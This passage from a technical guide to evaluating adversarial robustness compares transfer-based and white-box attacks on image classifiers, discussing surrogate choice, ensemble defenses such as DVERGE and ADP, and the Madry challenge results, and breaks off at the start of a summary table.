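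The difference is much larger for defenses that clean the image before classifying it. The same study attacked DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. Examples made on the classifier alone succeeded 6.0% of the time, and examples made through a simple blurring filter succeeded 7.4% to 7.8% of the time. Examples made through a different diffusion-based cleaner, which takes only three denoising steps, succeeded 63.6% of the time. These same examples fooled eight cleaning defenses 79.5% of the time on average, or 80.4% if the average includes the classifier with no defense. An evaluator who had used only the classifier alone and the blurring filter would have concluded that DiffPure stops over 90% of transfer attacks.

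However, the surrogate and the target used the same classifier after the cleaning step, so the attacker had the target classifier's weights. The researchers reply that sharing a classifier can't explain the result on its own, because examples made with the blurring filters rarely fooled DiffPure even though the filters were paired with the same classifier. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on a private classifier. The 63.6% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who knows which public classifier the defender uses.

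Averages over many defenses also change a lot with the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues attacked 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, which had an average clean accuracy of 87.7%. The strongest of nine attacks from undefended surrogates lowered average accuracy to 83.1%, while the strongest attack from a defended surrogate lowered it to 70.5%. The second drop was 3.73 times as large, although in both cases the budget was 8/255 and the attacker had no access to the targets.

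### Whether robust surrogates transfer better

Three studies compared defended with undefended surrogates and seem to disagree.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used two versions of one network as surrogates on ImageNet, one trained adversarially and one trained normally. They used larger groups of surrogates for attacks that need several. The targets were an undefended ResNet-50 and four defended models, three of them near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

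Fenaux and colleagues compared ordinary surrogates with the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models they had collected.

*Defense That Attacks* describes an experiment with four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The experiment used one attack, MIG, which adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one.

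The table shows how many percentage points the target's error changes when a defended surrogate replaces an undefended one. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues are for the median defended surrogate.

| Study and test set | Budget | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | −35.19 | +6.42 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | −25.05 | +2.52 |
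| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −50.58 | +6.46 |
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16/255 | +6.30 | +34.93 |

All three studies found that defended surrogates work better than undefended ones against defended targets, the targets that matter for scoring a defense. Their results differ on the size of the effect and on whether defended surrogates also work better against undefended targets.

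The budget probably explains much of the difference in size. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* ran PGD between the same four adversarially trained classifiers at two budgets. The average success rate was 5.8% at 4/255 and 37.2% at 16/255. Only the budget changed, so it accounts for the increase of about 31 points.

The budget may also explain the disagreement about undefended targets. A robust surrogate is hard to fool with a small perturbation, so an attack on it may produce few working examples to transfer. When PGD attacked these four classifiers directly, it fooled them on 14% to 42% of images at 4/255 and 63% to 95% at 16/255. At the larger budget, examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. This matches the result in *Defense That Attacks*, though the two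 surrogates also differ in architecture.

The surrogates' training may also explain the disagreement. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against perturbations of only 2/255, so they were mildly robust, while Djilani and colleagues deliberately chose very robust ones. No study has varied the budget and the strength of training separately. The type of target is a less likely explanation, because all three studies included ordinary ImageNet models among their targets. The choice of attack probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement either, because Fenaux and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates did better on undefended targets under almost every attack.

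#### How robust the surrogate has to be

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used all ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that a surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor in transfer success.

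This doesn't contradict the finding that defended surrogates beat undefended ones on defended targets, because all ten surrogates were defended. But ten models are too few to rule out a link. A correlation across ten models has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The safe conclusion for an evaluator is that having at least one defended surrogate matters more than having the most robust one available.

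#### Why a shared defense helps

Djilani and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of different models point in the same direction, averaging over 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the robust models differed greatly in design and size.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares models more coarsely, by mapping whether raising each color value in an image would increase a model's loss, lower it or barely change it. The maps of robust classifiers resemble one another and concentrate on the main object, while those of ordinary classifiers look like noise and resemble almost no other map. Adversarial training seems to make a model insensitive to most of the image, so an attack on an ordinary surrogate puts much of its perturbation where it has little effect on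 the robust target.

#### Exceptions

A defended surrogate can lose its defense during the attack. LGV, one of the strongest attacks on ordinary models, starts by training the surrogate further at a high learning rate. When Fenaux and colleagues ran it on their most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it added 89.5 points of error on undefended targets but only 3.8 on defended ones. Attacks from ordinary surrogates show the same pattern. Djilani and colleagues also suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness. An evaluator who adds a defended surrogate but attacks it only with LGV therefore probably adds little to a test that already uses ordinary surrogates.

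Some defended targets are also more vulnerable to ordinary surrogates than to robust ones. One of the nine defenses that Djilani and colleagues tested combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It had the second-highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 58.50%, yet several attacks made using ordinary surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled models with basic adversarial training. This is probably because its ordinary network shares weaknesses with those surrogates. Testing with only robust surrogates could therefore make this defense look better than it is.

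An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which kind of surrogate will work. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that examples made on a group of five models fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 target 63.5% of the time and a robust one 9.5%, and that the best group depended on the target. It suggests trying several groups on the first few images and keeping whichever works best. This takes extra attempts, so an attacker with ten uploads can do it, but one with a single login attempt can't.

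### Surrogates that the defense has already seen

A transfer score is also too high if the defense trained on the models that the evaluator uses to test it. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) show how large this effect can be. They trained five detectors of faked face images with adversarial examples from three attacks, then tested each detector on examples made on the other four detectors. The perturbation budget was 9/255. The table gives average attack success rates.

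| Training of the detector | Same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| Three attacks, run on its own architecture | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, run on all five architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

In the last row, the test used the same attacks and surrogates as training, and attack success fell to 6.2%. The same training made no difference on face images from another dataset.

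Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. On the original dataset, the third attack succeeded 38.9% to 39.9% of the time, roughly double the 20.1% for detectors trained on all three. Training on the other two attacks still helped. It lowered PGD's success rate, for example, from 89.8% to 39.5%, compared with no training on attacks. But reporting only the 6.2% would have greatly overstated the protection.

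The results on the second dataset call for more caution because the detectors were much less reliable on those faces even without an attack. The success rate appears to count every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, so part of the 57.0% may be errors the detectors would have made anyway.

A transfer score can still be too high when the test surrogates were held out of training, if they are closely related to the training surrogates. This applies to the PubDef test, where the unseen models came from the same few groups as the training surrogates.

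### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target has another way to get a surrogate that resembles it. The attacker trains a new model, called a substitute, on images labeled with the target's predictions instead of their original labels. The substitute learns to copy the target's mistakes, such as classifying a certain blurry truck as a ship, along with any other effects the defense has on the target's decisions. The attacker then runs white-box attacks on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

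Attacking through a substitute also helps against gradient masking. An independent copy of the defense would mask its gradients too, but a substitute can be an ordinary network trained only to match the target's answers, so its gradients are usable.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) used substitutes to test nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes. The nine included Xiao's model and ADP, which white-box attacks had already broken. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know whether such defenses might still stop an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

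They varied the attacker's strength. The weakest was an ordinary transfer attacker, which couldn't query the target and trained a model on the original labels. The others could query the target and had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, which on CIFAR-10 meant 500 to 50,000 labeled images. An attacker with very few images can also generate artificial ones and query the target for their labels. The researchers ran six attacks on each attacker's trained model.

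They scored each defense by its improvement over no defense:

$$A = D - V$$

A defense's improvement, A, is D − V, where D is the defended model's accuracy on the adversarial examples and V is the accuracy of an undefended network under the same type of attack. If an undefended network classifies 85% of the examples correctly and a defended one 95%, the defense adds only 10 points. If V is 40%, Mahmood and colleagues consider a defense effective only if A is at least 25 points.

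Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 points. This result mostly concerns defenses that transform the image, change the network's structure or combine several networks. It doesn't apply to adversarial training, which Mahmood and colleagues left out so that they could measure what each method added by itself.

Whether a substitute belongs in the test depends on how many queries an attacker can make. Labeling 50,000 images takes 50,000 queries. A photo-sharing site that closes accounts after ten uploads would probably detect this, but the same attack is easy if a company sells queries to its classifier by the thousand. An evaluator can run the attack with several query limits and report the score for each, so readers can pick the limit that fits their own system.

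### What queries add to an ensemble attack

Some attacks use queries to improve examples made on a group of surrogates. They typically start with a weighted combination of m surrogates:

$$\delta(w) \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, L(f_k(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The attacker submits x + δ(w). If the target still answers correctly, the attacker uses that answer to change the weights w, giving more influence to surrogates that seem to resemble the target, and tries again. Papers on these attacks report high success rates after only a few queries.

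*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the queries account for the attacks' success. Its 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet include some with surrogates from the same architectural family as the target, some with surrogates from different families, and some with a robust target. It compared eight published methods, which had originally used between 3 and 20 surrogates, with simple baselines such as giving every surrogate the same weight.

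Refining the attack with queries gave little or no benefit and, according to Brau and colleagues, never beat the plain average. Attackers did better by keeping the weights fixed and using each query only to check whether an example had worked. The published methods therefore seem to succeed mainly because they make several attempts.

The choice of surrogates mattered far more. Success rates were high when the surrogates came from the target's own family and fell sharply when they didn't. None of the methods worked well on robust targets.

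Djilani and colleagues' results for BASES, one of the eight methods, fit this account. Against a defended Swin-L, BASES succeeded 1.26% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% of the time with surrogates that included a defended Swin-B. The Swin-B and the target had the same developers and the same kind of training, so the Swin-B was very nearly a same-defense surrogate. The target's clean accuracy is 78.92%, so its transfer accuracy would be roughly 78% in the first case and 69% in the second, compared with 59.56% under white-box attack. Against a defended ResNet-50, doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success rate only from 13.76% to 14.05%, at what appears to be a perturbation budget of 16/255.

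The finding doesn't extend to every attack that uses queries. TREMBA uses surrogates to learn a small set of useful perturbation patterns, then searches among them by querying the target. In the same test, doubling the queries raised its success rate from 32.67% to 37.79%. The Square attack, which uses no surrogates, fooled the defended ResNet-50 16.05% of the time at 4/255, while none of the pure transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates exceeded 3%. If the threat model allows many queries, the evaluator should run an attack like these separately. If it allows only a few, equal weights and several different examples per image are a reasonable test.

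### Bias in attack papers and defense papers

Someone who proposes a new attack wants a high success rate, and the simplest way to get one is to choose easy targets and a large budget. Djilani and colleagues complain that researchers still design and test black-box attacks with large budgets, small networks and undefended targets. They also reviewed ten explanations of why adversarial examples transfer and found that the experiments behind five of them included no defended target. Li (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, had already criticized attack papers for unfair comparisons and for considering too few surrogates and targets. Wang and colleagues add that the lack of standard criteria may bias assessments of these attacks.

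The stricter tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* show the size of the bias. The researchers made adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested them on three other undefended classifiers. They started with the usual protocol, which uses a budget of 16/255 and counts any wrong answer as a success. They then lowered the budget, required a particular wrong answer, or did both. The table gives average success rates for PGD and three attacks designed to transfer well.

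| Attack | Any error, 16/255 | Any error, 4/255 | Chosen error, 16/255 | Chosen error, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The study argues that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage an image enough that many models misclassify it, even if they share no particular weakness. Damage alone is much less likely to produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. Two further controls were testing transfer between defended and undefended versions of the same architecture, and using only images that every system classified correctly before the attack.

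These controls are useful for studying why attacks transfer, but they don't make the score a better measure of a defense. Using a small budget, requiring a particular wrong answer and testing only on easy images all raise the target's measured accuracy. If the threat model allows a budget of 16/255 and any error benefits the attacker, every error within that budget should count, whether it comes from a weakness the models share or simply from damage to the image. The evaluator should take the budget and the attacker's goal from the threat model, and keep images that the target already gets wrong.

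Developers of defenses have the opposite incentive, and their papers often include only weak transfer tests. Mustafa and colleagues, for example, relied mainly on one undefended surrogate. Of the nine defenses that Mahmood and colleagues examined, only one had been tested in its original paper against an attacker comparable to theirs, with both training data and queries. Fenaux and colleagues note that even benchmarks of transfer attacks have relied entirely on undefended surrogates.

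The two biases can combine. A developer may choose an attack because the paper introducing it reports a very high success rate, then present the defense's resistance to it as strong evidence of robustness. In Djilani and colleagues' tests at 4/255, LGV examples made on an ordinary surrogate fooled an undefended ResNet-50 90.1% of the time, but only 2.9% of the time after basic adversarial training. Part of that difference is real robustness, since adversarial training protects the model. The rest comes from using the wrong surrogate, and the 2.9% figure isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

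### Seeing whether the score moves

The simplest check is to add the missing kinds of attack one at a time and count the new successes. Suppose a developer has tested a defense on 1,000 images with five attacks on ordinary surrogates, and the target withstands all of them on 820 images. The evaluator might then find the following:

| Attacks added to the test | Images on which the target withstands everything so far |
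|---|---|
| None | 820 |
| The same attacks on an adversarially trained model | 760 |
| The same attacks on a copy trained with the target's own defense | 610 |
| A newer attack, on all the surrogates | 600 |

The original score of 82% was at least 22 points too high for an attacker who can train a copy. The copy caused most of the drop, so the evaluator should train another from a different random seed and perhaps with a different architecture. If attacks made on the new copy break another 50 images, training more copies could well lower the score further, but if they break only two or three, more copies are unlikely to change it much. The counts in such a table also depend on the order of the attacks. The newer attack might have broken far more than ten images if it had been run first, so the evaluator should also report each attack's successes separately.

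A robust surrogate is the easiest to add, since RobustBench offers dozens to download. A same-defense surrogate takes more work because someone has to train it, but it is the only one that represents an attacker who has read the paper. *DVERGE* uses such surrogates in one of its tests. A same-defense surrogate should share no weights with the target. If they share a classifier or any other trained part, as in the DiffPure test, the result applies only to attackers who have that part.

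A newer attack won't always lower the score. When attacks were transferred between adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, OPS succeeded 5.9% of the time and plain PGD 5.8%, even though OPS was far stronger between ordinary models. But at 16/255, OPS succeeded 48.5% of the time and PGD 37.2%. The choice of attack matters more when some of the candidates are weak. With the median defended surrogate, the nine attacks Fenaux and colleagues ran raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 0.5 to 17.2 points. Adding two or three attacks that have done well against defended targets is better than adding the one with the highest published success rate.

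If using the same-defense copy doesn't change the score and the attacks also fail on the copy itself, the test provides no information about transfer. The next step is to make the adversarial examples on a version of the copy without the unusual component, or on a substitute model trained on the target's outputs.

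## Reading the two scores side by side

DVERGE reports both transfer and white-box accuracy at seven perturbation budgets. It also repeats the transfer test with surrogates that have the same defense as the target. The results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images let us work out why the two scores differ.

### How DVERGE trains an ensemble

A DVERGE ensemble averages the class probabilities of three, five or eight small networks, called sub-models. Sub-models with ordinary training learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that fools one tends to fool the rest. *DVERGE* leaves each sub-model with weaknesses but trains them to have different weaknesses, so that a transferred example rarely fools enough of them at once.

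Suppose a training step pairs a picture of a frog, x, with a picture of a truck, x_s. For sub-model i, the training procedure looks for a slightly altered truck that produces nearly the same values in one hidden layer, l, as the frog does:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A person still sees a truck, but sub-model i will probably classify the image as a frog. The other sub-models then train on this image with the label "truck". Each sub-model i therefore minimizes its loss on the images made with all the others:

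$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

Adversarial training requires a model to resist attacks on itself, while DVERGE only requires each sub-model to resist perturbations generated against the other sub-models. A sub-model can do this by relying on different non-robust features, which lowers clean accuracy only slightly. DVERGE ensembles classify 91% to 92% of clean images correctly, compared with 77% to 79% for adversarially trained ensembles of the same size.

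In three-model ensembles at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE sub-model also fooled another. For ADP, which trains sub-models to vary their predictions, the figure was 60% to 70%. GAL, which trains them to have gradients in different directions, still had two sub-models that shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples.

### Three scores for one defense

The transfer test used undefended ensembles of three, five and eight networks as surrogates. On each surrogate, the developers ran five attacks: PGD with momentum from three random starts (counted as three attacks), the random-resizing attack and the skip-connection attack. They ran each attack once with cross-entropy loss and once with a margin loss. This made 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 versions of each image, and the target had to classify all 30 correctly. The white-box test was 50-step PGD from five random starts.

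At ε = 0.03, which is close to the standard 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Attack | Three sub-models | Five sub-models | Eight sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Transfer from undefended surrogates | 51.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Transfer from DVERGE surrogates | 23.8% | 26.7% | 32.0% |
| White-box | 2.2% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Attacks transferred from undefended surrogates lower the three-model DVERGE ensemble's accuracy from 91.3% to 51.0%. An undefended ensemble falls to 0% on the same test, so DVERGE gives real protection. But its sub-models still rely on some features that ordinary networks also learn, and a transferred perturbation can exploit those.

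Accuracy falls to 23.8% when the attacker trains DVERGE ensembles as surrogates. A likely reason is that a perturbation has to exploit several different weaknesses to fool a DVERGE surrogate, so it has a better chance of exploiting some that the target shares. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

An attacker with the target's own weights doesn't have to guess which weaknesses the sub-models have, and accuracy falls to 2.2%. The developers expected a low white-box score because DVERGE distributes weaknesses among the sub-models but doesn't remove them.

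The gap between 51.0% and 2.2% is 48.8 points. About 27 of them depend on the attacker not copying the defense, and about 22 on the weights staying secret. A company that publishes its method but keeps its weights secret should therefore plan for accuracy of 23.8% or lower.

The white-box attack also used only five attempts per image, compared with 30 in each transfer test. A more thorough white-box test could only have widened the gap.

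### Rankings that reverse

The choice of score can decide which defense looks better. The table compares eight-model ensembles, with undefended surrogates in the transfer tests.

| Ensemble | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.4% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 75.1% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 0.9% |
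| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 70.9% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 82.8% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

At ε = 0.01, DVERGE scores 7.0 points higher than adversarial training on transfer accuracy but 14.4 points lower on white-box accuracy. At ε = 0.03, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raises transfer accuracy from 74.9% to 76.8% but lowers white-box accuracy from 48.9% to 40.8%.

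Both reversals come from clean accuracy. At ε = 0.01, DVERGE loses 5.9 points under the transfer attacks (91.1% to 85.2%). The adversarially trained ensemble loses only 1.2 (79.4% to 78.2%), but it starts almost 12 points lower. Likewise, at ε = 0.03, the combined defense loses 8.2 points and plain adversarial training loses 4.5. When an attack is weak, a model would have made most of its errors anyway, so the model with higher clean accuracy tends to score higher.

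A company that faces only transfer attacks still benefits from DVERGE's higher transfer accuracy, because its users get more correct answers. But the higher score isn't evidence that DVERGE is harder to attack. Reporting clean accuracy next to both scores lets readers distinguish higher accuracy from greater resistance to attack.

The 1.9-point transfer gain at ε = 0.03 is small for a test on 1,000 images, but ensembles of three and five sub-models showed similar gains (2.1 and 2.8 points). The white-box loss grew with the size of the ensemble, from 4.1 points to 6.3 and 8.1. The DVERGE paper attributes this to the way the two training losses are added. With more sub-models, the DVERGE part of the sum becomes larger and training puts less weight on robust features.

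The choice of surrogates may also explain some of the adversarially trained ensembles' transfer accuracy. Adversarial examples made on undefended surrogates work poorly against adversarially trained targets, and the same-defense test covered only ADP, GAL and DVERGE. At ε = 0.01, attacks from DVERGE surrogates reduce the eight-model DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 77.7%, slightly below the 78.2% for adversarial training. A fair comparison would also require attacking the adversarially trained ensemble from adversarially trained surrogates.

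### Settings that raise one score and lower the other

Changing a single training setting can produce the same kind of reversal. DVERGE's training budget is the largest change allowed when it makes its altered training images. Raising this budget from 0.05 to 0.07 improved the eight-model version's transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 63.6% to 71.3%, but lowered its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 57.9% to 52.4%.

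The developers suspect that the larger training budget leaves some pairs of sub-models with shared weaknesses. In one five-model ensemble trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made on the second sub-model fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made on the fourth fooled the second. A white-box attacker can exploit such a pair. Surrogates outside the ensemble don't necessarily share the pair's weakness, so the transfer score can rise while white-box accuracy falls.

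In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found a similar conflict in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. Both effects appeared in single models and in ensembles. Query-based attacks, like white-box attacks, search for weaknesses in the target itself.

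Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to smoothness, meaning how gradually the model's gradient changes from one input to the next. Higher learning rates tend to produce smoother models. A smooth model is harder to attack directly, as this lower limit on the size of a successful perturbation δ suggests:

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here c is how much the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, g is the gradient, and σ measures the curvature of the loss, which is low for a smooth model. If c = 1 and the gradient has length 10, the limit is 0.08 when σ = 10 and 0.02 when σ = 40.

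Zimmer and Karame argue that transfer attacks work best on smooth targets because surrogates are usually smooth, and a less smooth target's gradients line up less well with the surrogate's. This claim depends mainly on the experiments, because in their formula for the highest possible transfer rate, the greater curvature of a less smooth target raises the limit, and only the poorer match between gradients lowers it.

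Shared weaknesses can also grow without much change in how easy each model is to attack. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure them by counting how many different perturbations of an input an attacker needs to fool most of a group of M models:

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\big\{|V| : \text{the inputs in } V \text{ together fool at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\big\}$$

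In this formula, δ is the share of models that the attacker can leave unfooled. With 20 models and a target of 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. If two perturbations are enough, the measure is 2/20 = 0.1. If each model needs its own perturbation, the measure is 17/20 = 0.85.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits on labels from one shared teacher network. Fooling 85% of them then took substantially fewer perturbations, while attacks on the individual models succeeded about as often as before. White-box scores for each model would not have shown the change. It matters when choosing surrogates because, if many public models learn from the same teacher, an attacker can expect examples made on one to work on more of the others.

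### When transfer accuracy is lower

ADP shows the opposite pattern from DVERGE. These are the accuracies of its eight-model version:

| Budget | White-box | Transfer from undefended surrogates | Transfer from ADP surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.7% | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.04 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At ε = 0.02, ADP withstands the white-box attack on an average of 49 of the 1,000 test images, but withstands attacks transferred from undefended surrogates on only four. The white-box attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 45 images, and true robust accuracy on the test images is at most 0.4%. *DVERGE* suggests obfuscated gradients as the cause. Tramèr and colleagues needed only better optimization to break ADP.

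An evaluator who looked only at the other columns could easily have missed the problem. At ε = 0.01, white-box accuracy is lower than transfer accuracy, as expected, so testing only at that budget would not have revealed it. At ε = 0.02, the order is also as expected with ADP surrogates, with accuracy of 5.6% under transfer attack and 4.9% under white-box attack.

ADP surrogates produce weaker attacks on ADP than undefended surrogates do at all four budgets, probably because they share the target's misleading gradients. DVERGE surrogates, however, produce stronger attacks on DVERGE than undefended ones do.

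### Stronger white-box tests of ensembles

DVERGE's white-box scores didn't trigger this warning, but they were also too high. Its developers had checked that their attack converged, finding that an increase from 50 to 1,000 steps, with one random start at ε = 0.01, lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. In 2022, *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu) introduced a white-box attack designed for ensembles and showed that recent ensemble defenses, including DVERGE, were all at least somewhat less robust than reported.

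Yu and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary attacks work poorly on these ensembles. First, most of the ensembles average their sub-models' probabilities, and when a sub-model is very confident, its probabilities barely change with small changes in the image, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Second, diversity training makes the sub-models' gradients point in different directions. If one sub-model's gradient for a pixel is +3 and another's is −2, the average is only +0.5, and following it makes the second sub-model harder to fool.

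An attacker can fool an ensemble without fooling every sub-model. Suppose three sub-models give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%. Two of the three are right, but the average is 40%, so the ensemble is wrong. MORA exploits this by reweighting each sub-model's gradient at every step according to how easy that sub-model is to attack. It could fool ADP, GAL and DVERGE even when most of their sub-models were still right.

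Under MORA, most of the ensemble defenses had accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02. The eight-model DVERGE ensemble had scored 26.3% at that budget in the original white-box test. Ensembles that combined their sub-models by voting or adding logits were also vulnerable.

Newer papers often test ensembles together with adversarial training, which makes the names in their tables misleading. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists DVERGE at 44.27% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. This is far above the original 2.2% to 10.7% because the version tested includes adversarial training. The comparable result is the 40.8% to 44.1% that DVERGE's developers measured for the combined defense at ε = 0.03.

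Their own method, CEAT, gives extra weight to training images on which the other sub-models disagree. With three sub-models, the extra weight for the first depends on the probabilities h_b and h_c that the other two give the correct class:

$$\text{weight} = e^{\mu\,|h_b-h_c|}$$

With μ = 5, an image on which the other two agree has a weight of 1, while one with probabilities of 90% and 10% has a weight of about 55. A second setting, λ, does the same for clean images. Li and colleagues compared the following ensembles on CIFAR-10:

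| Ensemble | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, λ = 5 and μ = 1 | 89.14% | 52.07% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, λ = 1 and μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The first CEAT version beats FASTEN under one white-box attack, PGD, but loses to it under another, AutoAttack. The second version leads FASTEN by 7.8 points under PGD and by 4.0 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack doesn't reweight sub-models as MORA does, so an attack designed for ensembles might narrow the lead further. Li and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between an ensemble's own sub-models, but that isn't transfer accuracy, because an outside attacker doesn't have those sub-models.

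*Two is Better than One* (2025), for example, still uses older methods, building compact ensembles with the training losses of ADP, GAL and DVERGE. But the strongest white-box results for combined models come from much larger, adversarially trained networks. One RobustBench entry combines a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16 and has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Because the networks are so much larger, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from combining them.

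### The Madry challenges

Public contests can get more people working on both scores. In *mnist challenge* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack a network they had trained on handwritten digits with the adversarial training method from their paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They published the code and the architecture but kept the weights and the random seed secret. After closing the transfer leaderboard, they released the weights and opened a white-box leaderboard for the same network. They ran a second contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), in the same way.

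The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the network's accuracy under some of the entries. The CIFAR-10 white-box results go up to August 2018.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, single step on an undefended network, margin loss | 96.08% | 85.23% |
| Transfer, PGD on an adversarially trained copy | 97.79% | 63.39% |
| Best transfer entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
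| White-box, single step | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| White-box, PGD from one start | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| White-box, PGD with restarts | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Best white-box entry | 88.00% | 44.71% |

On MNIST, accuracy was 92.52% under a single PGD run and 92.76% under the best transfer attack, which would have suggested that keeping the weights secret made almost no difference. Accuracy under a PGD run with a margin loss was 93.04%, slightly higher than under the transfer attack. This gap correctly indicated that the white-box attack was too weak. Running PGD from 50 starts lowered accuracy to 89.62%, and by August 2021 other attacks had lowered it to 88.00%.

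On CIFAR-10, the same single-step attack with a margin loss left 85.23% accuracy when it used an undefended network as the surrogate and 67.25% when it used an adversarially trained copy. With only the undefended surrogate, the gap between the transfer score and the best white-box score would have been 40.5 points. The best transfer entry, PGD on the adversarially trained copy, reduced the gap to 18.7 points.

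A gap is also hard to interpret without the two scores behind it. At ε = 0.03, eight-model DVERGE has a gap of 21.3 points when the surrogates share its defense, close to the 18.7 points for Madry's network. But DVERGE's scores are 32.0% and 10.7%, while those of Madry's network are 63.39% and 44.71%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, although Madry's network clearly scores higher on both measures.

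Each result on the transfer leaderboards is for one submitted attack, so the per-example worst case over all submissions could be lower. The organizers told entrants how the network had classified each of their images, so anyone who submitted twice could learn from the first attempt. The transfer boards were open for only a few months in 2017, before most of the strong transfer attacks existed, while the MNIST white-box board stayed open until May 2022. On CIFAR-10, the transfer board listed only the organizers' own first entries, so a skilled attacker today could probably push accuracy below 63.39%.

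### What each combination of scores means

In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to comparable defenses at the same budget, and an undefended model should be the baseline. The third row also applies whenever transfer accuracy is lower than white-box accuracy, even if both are low, as with ADP at ε = 0.02.

| Transfer accuracy | White-box accuracy | What it probably means | What to test next |
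|---|---|---|---|
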